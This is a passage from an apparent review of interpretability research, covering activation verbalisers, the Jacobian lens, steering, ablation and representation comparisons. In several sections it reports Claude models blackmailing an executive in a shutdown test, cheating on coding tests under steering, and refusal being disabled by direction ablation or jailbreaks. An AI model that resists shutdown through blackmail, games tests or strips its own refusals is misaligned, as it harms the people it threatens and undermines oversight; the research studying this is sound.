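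Neurons preserve a larger share of a model's behaviour than transcoders do, but transcoder features match specific phrases more often. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases and found a suitable transcoder feature for 75.6 per cent of the phrases, but a suitable neuron for almost none.

The number of functions a neuron has may also depend on whether researchers look at what activates it or what it contributes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the question of who wrote the last of the four Gospels, but in both cases it contributes the word "John". That makes the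 neuron easy to describe, although a shared name is a fairly shallow thing for a network to have learned.

They also found that changing a fact in a model's output usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. Someone reading the model's activity would then have to combine many readable neurons to recover the information stored in the model.

*Media Monitor* reports that MIT Technology Review collected three objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall state of interpretability.

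Potts's objection is less persuasive now, because the companion paper came out three weeks after these comments. Hilton's is still persuasive, because someone could describe every neuron correctly without knowing how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. So even if 90 per cent of poles have one main job, people may understand only a tiny part of the computation.

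### Translating activations into prose

An activation can also be described in ordinary prose instead of as a set of separate units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two language models to turn an activation into text and back. The verbaliser writes a few paragraphs describing the activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from.

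The two models first train on Claude's summaries of text, after which they explain about 0.3 or 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the finished systems explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve, although some gains are modest. On one classification test, for example, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

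The variance explained is hard to interpret as a measure of understanding. The reconstructor is a copy of the model, so it could recompute the activation almost perfectly from a description that repeated the original input word for word, and no one would learn what the activation represents. The verbaliser could also hide information in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly.

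Editing the descriptions provides better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme to match the edit about half the time. In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and a random change to the activation had less effect. This edit never mentioned odd numbers, so the description had captured something the model was using to choose.

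The descriptions also helped solve a problem with an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in another language.

But the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model is reading, and further training did not make these less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and claims are more reliable when they recur across several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text, but have no such check for claims about what the model believes. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*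 cautions that even an implausible description might accurately describe the model's computation.

The verbaliser resembles a reporter trained without human answers, so it has no mistaken human labels to imitate. But its reward depends on whether another model can rebuild the activation from the description, not on whether the description is true. If a predictor had a concept that people lack, the verbaliser might describe it in a roundabout way, omit it, or replace it with the nearest familiar idea.

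### The words a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, introduced a more direct way to attach words to activations, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation affects the model's final layer, at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J. The score of every token in the vocabulary is then

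softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends, on average across contexts, to make the model say at some point. Each token has its own direction in the layer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

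The same swap can affect answers to many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps of number words did poorly, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens misses its representation of them.

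### A tenth of the variance

The researchers define the J-space as the activations that can be made by combining a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions could explain.

The other 90 per cent may still be readable. The researchers took the model's typical activation for a familiar concept, by asking it to "Tell me about" that concept, and measured how much of it lay inside the J-space. Typically, only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance did, so most of the representation of even a familiar concept lies where this lens can't read it. Most of the dictionary features they compared with the J-space also lay largely outside it, and these mainly concerned syntax and other low-level bookkeeping.

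Some behaviour depends heavily on the small readable part. The researchers repeated their swaps using only one part of a concept's representation at a time. In the first test, the model chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. In the second test, the model answered a two-step question, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer was the most likely output.

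| Test | Word directions | Part inside the J-space | Part outside the J-space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming a chosen item | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step question | 60% | 61% | 28% |

Even the successes in the last column seem to depend on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant word directions at their normal strengths, so that later layers could not write the new concept into the J-space, the success rates fell to zero and 6 per cent.

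Other behaviour hardly depends on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked the model to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have represented the language somewhere the swap did not affect.

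In a further experiment on fourteen tasks, researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, over a range of layers, but kept those for words the model was about to say. This barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given passage. On two-step questions, accuracy fell almost to zero at the strongest setting. Performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Maths problems suffered much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally. The J-space is nearly essential for some tasks and almost irrelevant to others, so no single percentage describes how much behaviour it predicts.

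The lens can also reveal concepts that do not appear in a model's output. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 is given information that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing these and related words reduced the rate at which the model stated that it was in a test from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds, so its belief that it was in a test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

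The lens is limited as evidence about ontology mismatch because it can only return single tokens from the model's vocabulary. A concept that no token expresses would appear as a mixture of related words or not at all. The lens also finds little of interest in the first third of the layers, either because there is little there or because the method fails to detect it. The researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might run outside the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does.

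## Interventions that test whether a concept is used

A probe or lens can show that activations contain a concept, but to show that the model's later computation depends on it, researchers have to change the activations. If swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude's middle layers had left the answer at 8 legs, "spider" would have been readable there but irrelevant to the answer. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte, 2026) sorts accounts of representation from several fields into three levels: information that is present, information in a format that something downstream could use, and information that something downstream does use. A simple probe with a high score is good evidence for the first level and some evidence for the second. Information can be present and usable without being used. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues,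 2026) cites models that encode linguistic properties their training task did not require.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

Suppose a model answers "yen" when asked for the currency of the country where Kyoto is. It might first identify the country as Japan, or it might have learned to go straight from Kyoto to the yen. A researcher has found a direction d, of length 1, in a middle layer's activations. An activation's score is its dot product with d, and scores are high for Japan and low for Germany. For simplicity, suppose the layer has three neurons and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation for the Kyoto question is h = (3, 4, 1), so its score is h · d = 5. The activation for the same question about Munich is s = (−3, 1, 2), so its score is s · d = −1.

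| Intervention on the Kyoto question | Formula | New activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | h − (h · d)d | (0, 0, 1) |
| Steering at strength 2 | h + 2d | (4.2, 5.6, 1) |
| Swap along d | h + (s · d − h · d)d | (−0.6, −0.8, 1) |
| Swap of the whole activation | s | (−3, 1, 2) |

Ablation tests whether the model needs the information the layer holds along direction d. If the model stops answering "yen", it probably needs that information, unless the ablation has damaged the model in general. If it still answers "yen", it may still use the direction but also have a copy of the information elsewhere. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, later components can partly compensate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that ablation is imprecise when the same neurons carry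 information about several concepts.

Steering tests whether adding d is enough to change the output. Adding d to the Munich activation should make "yen" more likely. But that would also happen if d had nothing to do with countries and merely made the model say "yen".

The swap along d tests a more specific prediction. It replaces the component along d with the value the model computed for another input, so the answer should change to "euro". The same swap should also change the capital from Tokyo to Berlin and the language from Japanese to German. If only the currency changes, d probably represents the currency rather than the country. Swapping Kyoto for Osaka should change none of these answers, and an equally large change in a random direction should have little effect. Anthropic's swap of "France" for "China" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed several related answers.

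Swapping the whole activation shows only that the answer depends on something at that layer and token.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) gave a well-known early demonstration in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found a direction for refusal in chat models by subtracting one average activation from another, then ablated it at every layer and token. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a standard test set. Ablation effectively disabled these refusals, and adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

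Later work suggests that refusal is less unified than this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that were too vague. The directions were distinct, but steering with them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much. Ablation left other components of refusal in place, so a direction can control a behaviour without being the model's only representation of it.

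*Minionese* (2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that is more relevant to ELK. They found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and for refusing it. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A reporter that read only the refusal direction would wrongly report that the model represented the request as safe.

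### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied steering to a much larger set of concepts. They chose 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who feels the emotion without the text naming it. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onward, then over all the stories for an emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated properties of the text, they also removed from the resulting vectors the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

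The fact that these vectors are readable is, on its own, weak evidence about the model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested older word vectors, which ignore context, on a replication of the stories covering 12 emotions. Averaging the vectors of a story's words was enough to rank stories with a given emotion above others 84 to 88 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. A story about grief uses words that often appear near "grief", even if it never uses that word. Sofroniew and colleagues have better evidence from prompts in which only a number changes. The model's fear-related activity rises as a user's reported dose of a painkiller goes from safe to dangerous, which averaged word vectors could not explain. Barenholtz also says that this baseline cannot explain the steering results.

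In one steering experiment, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and its choices were used to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. The researchers then steered with emotion vectors on the words describing half of the activities, keeping the other half as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated 212 points above another would be chosen over it about 77 per cent of the time. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how well that vector had predicted the model's preferences before steering.

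Two further experiments concerned misbehaviour. The first used a version of the shutdown scenario in which the model can blackmail an executive over an affair. The researchers ran it on an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognises the scenario as a test. In the second, the model has to write code that sums a list faster than is realistically possible, and it can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. The table shows how often the model blackmailed or cheated when the researchers added or subtracted a vector 5 per cent the size of a typical activation.

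| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

A vector that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to have opposite effects when added and subtracted. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the difference between good and bad moods doesn't fully explain the results either. In the example where the model cheated while steered towards "desperate", its writing showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone reading only the text would have missed a cause of the cheating.

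The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a fictional character. The researchers found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. They do not claim that the model feels anything, that they found the only causes of blackmail, or that emotions have a special status among the model's concepts. They think the model learned these concepts largely from human writing. Interventions on networks trained on Othello moves or fluid flows are better evidence about which concepts a network develops without human writing.

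### Tracing a circuit

Steering shows that a concept affects an output, but not which intermediate steps produce the effect. Circuit tracing breaks the computation into features and estimates how strongly each one affects later features. This produces an attribution graph that connects the words of a prompt to the answer through intermediate features. Researchers can then test a predicted connection by intervening on a feature in the graph.

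Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, traced such pathways backwards in three open models that had to name the emotion in a passage. They first ablated late features to see which most affected the score for the right emotion word. They then ablated earlier features to see which most affected those late features, and did the same for the earliest layers. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced 105 features for six emotions. Twenty-eight came from the earlier stages, and most of those concerned syntax and served several emotions. "Disgust" had only two strong features of its own. The total depends partly on the method, which kept only the top 5 per cent of features at each stage, so it doesn't show that 105 features are enough to recognise the emotions.

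In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's downstream connections help to predict whether steering with it will work. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, two of its features appear to represent green. Both respond to similar text and favour similar output words. Suppressing the first has no effect, while suppressing the second changes the answer to "red". The first feature connects mainly to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and the second to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". Anthropic therefore tested the first feature on a question asking for green's numerical code, and suppressing it changed the answer.

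The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group could change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the passages that most activated each feature. Its score was 0.446 with the output words that each feature makes more likely added, 0.381 with downstream connections added instead, and 0.355 with both. In a group of five, 0.355 would put the right feature in position 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for a random ordering. The improvement is modest and the study is small and preliminary, but the result suggests that the usual descriptions of features leave out much of what matters. For example, a feature that is active on passages about a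 hidden camera might help a model describe cameras without affecting its prediction of what a camera will show.

### When steering fails

Steering vectors that work on average can do nothing on some inputs, or have the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2025) studied why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and activations for answers that did not.

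Braun's steering tended to be more reliable for behaviours where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. If the activations for two pairs of answers differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average difference is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with either. If they differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the similarity rises to 0.95. Steering also tended to be more reliable when the vector cleanly separated the activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept or doesn't use it.

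A strong enough intervention can also push a model's activations outside their normal range. In Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail scenario, adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it. At the highest strength, the model was more inclined to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to use as a threat. Someone who tested only that strength might have concluded that anger discourages blackmail. Testing a range of strengths helps avoid such mistakes, as does comparing each intervention with the variation in ordinary activations.

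### When swaps succeed for the wrong reason

A swap can also produce exactly the predicted answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden neurons that returns its input. The first neuron holds the input but doesn't connect to the output. The second connects to the output but is always 0. The third holds the input and passes it on. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so an input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

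Now suppose a researcher takes the value along the direction halfway between the first two neurons from the run with input 5 and swaps it into the run with input 1. The runs differ by 4 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, so the swap adds 2 to each neuron, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the network stored its input along this direction and used it. But neither neuron affects the output when the network runs normally.

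Makelov and colleagues suggest detecting this illusion by repeating the swap with only the part of the direction that connects to the output. In this example, that part is the second neuron, which is 0 in both runs, so the swap would change nothing.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares swapping activity along one direction with swapping all the activity at the same site. It revisits a task in which a model reads about two people and predicts which of them receives something from the other. In Makelov and colleagues' results, swapping along one illusory direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the whole block's activity increased it slightly, by 8 per cent. An effect that disappears when all the activity is swapped is suspicious. But the test isn't decisive, because the direction Makelov and colleagues judged genuine also had a larger effect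 than swapping its whole site. Checking for unusually large edits would not help either, since a swap along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two activations. Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that effects through idle pathways can still be meaningful.

Both pathways can even be active in ordinary use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but doesn't use it to choose between "is" and "are". Gender is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a separate number makes the verb singular at −0.5 and plural at 0.5. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5), and the same phrase with "woman" gives (1, −0.5). Replacing the first phrase's component along the diagonal with the second's adds 1 to both numbers, giving (0, 0.5), and the model continues with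 "are". This makes it look as if the model makes verbs plural for women.

The researchers found spurious features like this in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a map of the activations until swaps produce the answers a researcher predicts. This training rewards linking any direction that distinguishes the inputs with any direction that changes the output.

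### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search belongs to the causal abstraction framework, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about how models work. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the network. Researchers can first transform the activations with any reversible map from a class they choose, so the variable need not correspond to a single neuron.

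Finding that a network matches an algorithm is uninformative if the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that different inputs never produce the same activation and that, at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output. Each activation then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm itself and choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

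Their experiments on predicting who receives something went further than the theorem. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained Pythia models 100 per cent of the time, although those models couldn't do the task. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most complicated map gave an almost perfect match at every stage of training, while a linear map came close only once the model had learned the task.

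The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, not that researchers can learn one that works on new examples. The learned map largely failed on names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard. Restricting the search to linear maps also helps, but the false link between gender and verbs shows that it isn't enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, nobody knew of a pretrained language model that used a variable it represented non-linearly. That makes the restriction look reasonable, although most searches had assumed linearity.

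A complicated enough reporter in ELK could likewise construct an answer that the predictor had never computed.

### Representations that can be wrong

A state may carry information and affect behaviour without representing what a researcher thinks it does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when an activation represents a property: it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activation can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation need not include the third criterion, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

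*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why error is difficult to define using correlations alone. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. When the horse triggers it, the state might incorrectly represent a dog, or it might correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. One influential response is that what a state represents depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it.

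Similarly, a direction in the SmartVault predictor might represent the diamond or anything that looks like one. If a replica activates the direction and the predictor forecasts that the stone will scratch steel, the predictor is treating the replica as a diamond, and the direction misrepresents the stone. If the predictor instead forecasts that the stone will crack under a hammer like glass, the direction probably represents only the appearance. Researchers could swap the direction's value and check forecasts that depend on what the stone is made of. This would help to distinguish the diamond from what a person watching the camera would believe, but only if people know of a consequence that differs between the two.

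### Which tests are persuasive together

Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting where an intervention should have an effect and which quantities it should and shouldn't change. A swap that changes the model's answers about a country's capital, currency and language, but not its answer to an unrelated sum, is far more convincing than one that changes a single answer.

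A direction is more trustworthy if researchers found it without using the results of the interventions, for example by subtracting averages. A method trained to make swaps succeed can much more easily connect unrelated directions. The swapped values should come from ordinary inputs. The effect should hold for new names and wordings, remain after researchers remove any part of the direction that doesn't connect to the output, and be absent from an untrained network. Ablating the direction should also damage the answers that the swap changed, although an ablation that has no effect is weaker evidence because other components may compensate.

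By this standard, the country swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are stronger evidence for a shared concept than the refusal direction, which researchers tested mainly on one behaviour. Anthropic's researchers did not tune the word directions to make the swaps succeed, but fewer than half of the swaps in their wider test worked at normal strength. The emotion vectors affected several behaviours in sensible and opposite ways. However, the main experiments relied on steering, so they are better evidence that desperation affects the model's behaviour than that each vector represents exactly the emotion in its label.

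## Comparing representations across models and modalities

An intervention shows how one network uses a concept, but another network might represent the same world differently. If networks with different designs and training data consistently organize concepts in the same way, that organization is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues predicts such convergence even across modalities (kinds of input, such as images and text). The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so good models of either should develop similar representations.

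### The original test

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the images to vision models of several sizes. Some of the vision models had learned to classify labelled images, others had learned from images alone, and the CLIP models had learned to match images with captions. If the hypothesis is right, two images that a vision model represents similarly should tend to have captions that a language model represents similarly.

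Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among the vision models, CLIP was the most similar to the language models, as expected from its training. But the highest similarity score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

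Their study of colour shows how such agreement could arise without training a model on images and text together. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then arranged the colours so that those often found near each other were close together. This arrangement roughly matched that of colour words in language models, as well as one based on how similar the colours look to people.

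### Two measures of similarity

Researchers compare two models by looking at how the same items relate to one another within each model. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the models may have different numbers of neurons and the neurons have no common order.

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an item's k closest neighbours on which two models agree:

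s = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where n is the number of items and N_A(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in model A. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with a vision model called DINOv2 and a small OpenLLaMA model, and got 0.135 at k = 10. On average, then, the two models shared 1.35 neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) = 10/1,023, or about 0.01. So the agreement is about 14 times what chance would give, but the models still disagree on more than eight neighbours out of ten.

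A score like this doesn't require much shared detail. Suppose the items fell into about 14 groups of 75, such as portraits, maps and buildings, and the two models agreed perfectly on the groups but arranged the items inside each group independently. Each item would have 74 others in its group, and two random choices of ten from those 74 would overlap by 10/74, or about 0.135, on average.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of items instead of only close neighbours. Each model gets a table K whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of its activations for items i and j. Centring the table, written K̄, removes the row and column averages. With L̄ as the second model's centred table,

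CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs. It is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Here are two invented models that place six items along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Apple | Pear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

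Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score at k = 1 is 1. CKA is only about 0.25, because one model has animals in the middle and the other has vehicles there.

Huh and colleagues first used CKA and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to a measure based on nearest neighbours, partly because the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That reason is sensible, but their main result still depends on a measure they chose after CKA had shown little.

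Yao and colleagues argue that no one can judge the hypothesis true or false without first specifying which differences between models to ignore. Allowing any linear map between two models can make convergence almost trivial, because with 1,024 items and at least as many dimensions, such a map can usually send one model's activations to any target. If only rotations and reflections are allowed, the distances between items must match exactly across models, which is generally impossible for models of different designs.

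### Chance agreement in wide and deep models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width. If someone shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the images, the average CKA is

√(d_A × d_B) / (n − 1),

where d_A and d_B are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their activations vary a lot. With 1,024 items, two models with an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.10 on shuffled data, and two with 500 would score about 0.49. The chance level of the neighbour score depends only on k and n, so width doesn't affect it.

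The other reason is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the matches many times and repeating the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. The score that only 5 per cent of the results exceed becomes the threshold τ. The calibrated score is

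max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

so a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the ranking of the language models by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to share which items are neighbours but not how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it.

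The calibration may overcorrect. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the pair of layers with the highest chance score sets the threshold, even if the real agreement is in other layers. As models grow, that chance score can rise faster than the real score. The table shows the correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA score, before and after calibration.

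| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence at the global scale is still an open question.

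I would be wary of either trend, though.

 

Normalising the activations differently changed the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three model sizes each in this analysis, too few to establish a trend.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

In a set of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may just be another vehicle, because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the gallery, the set of items that can count as neighbours, first to a million Wikipedia items and then to 15 million items from the LAION web collection. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1.

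In a larger gallery, the vision model and the language model both find better neighbours, but they choose different ones. The vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger galleries, so gallery size alone doesn't explain the fall in scores between vision and language models.

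A score of 0.008 means that the models share, on average, less than a tenth of one neighbour out of ten. This is still about 12,000 times the chance level of 10 in 15 million. In the earlier example, models that agreed only on groups would need about 12,000 groups of 1,250 items to reach this score, far more than a dozen broad categories. The figure of 12,000 is probably too high, because many of the matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected in the large galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

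They also tested whether the trend between language-model ability and agreement with DINOv2 has continued, using 55 models that included recent ones. It hasn't on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the recent models' agreement less accurately than the recent average did. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction. In the million-item gallery, it disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k was 1 per cent of the gallery.

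Short captions leave out most of what is in a picture, which could explain some of the disagreement. Huh and colleagues found that denser captions raise the score. Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and found that agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by a method that ranks all the distances.

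Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share coarse categories but organise the details differently, though their results show that some of the detail is shared too. Among photographs of a single category, the agreement between image and text models on the ranking of distances was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between two vision models.

### What counts as local

Gröger and colleagues say that local agreement survives and Koepke and colleagues say that it collapses, but they mean different things by "local". Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the closest 1 per cent. In a gallery of 15 million, the closest 1 per cent is 150,000 items, which could include most kinds of vehicle. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement on the closest 1 per cent stays steady as the gallery grows, but they regard this as coarse agreement and reserve "fine" for agreement on the closest ten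 out of millions.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern with galleries of 256 to 16,384 photographs. As the gallery grew, the typical score between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Each doubling of the gallery cut the score by about a third, whereas chance agreement would have halved. Scores between small language models that differed only in their random seed barely changed.

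The finer scale often matters more for eliciting latent knowledge, because a diamond and a good replica would be in the same 1 per cent of almost any gallery.

### Shared links and shared attributes

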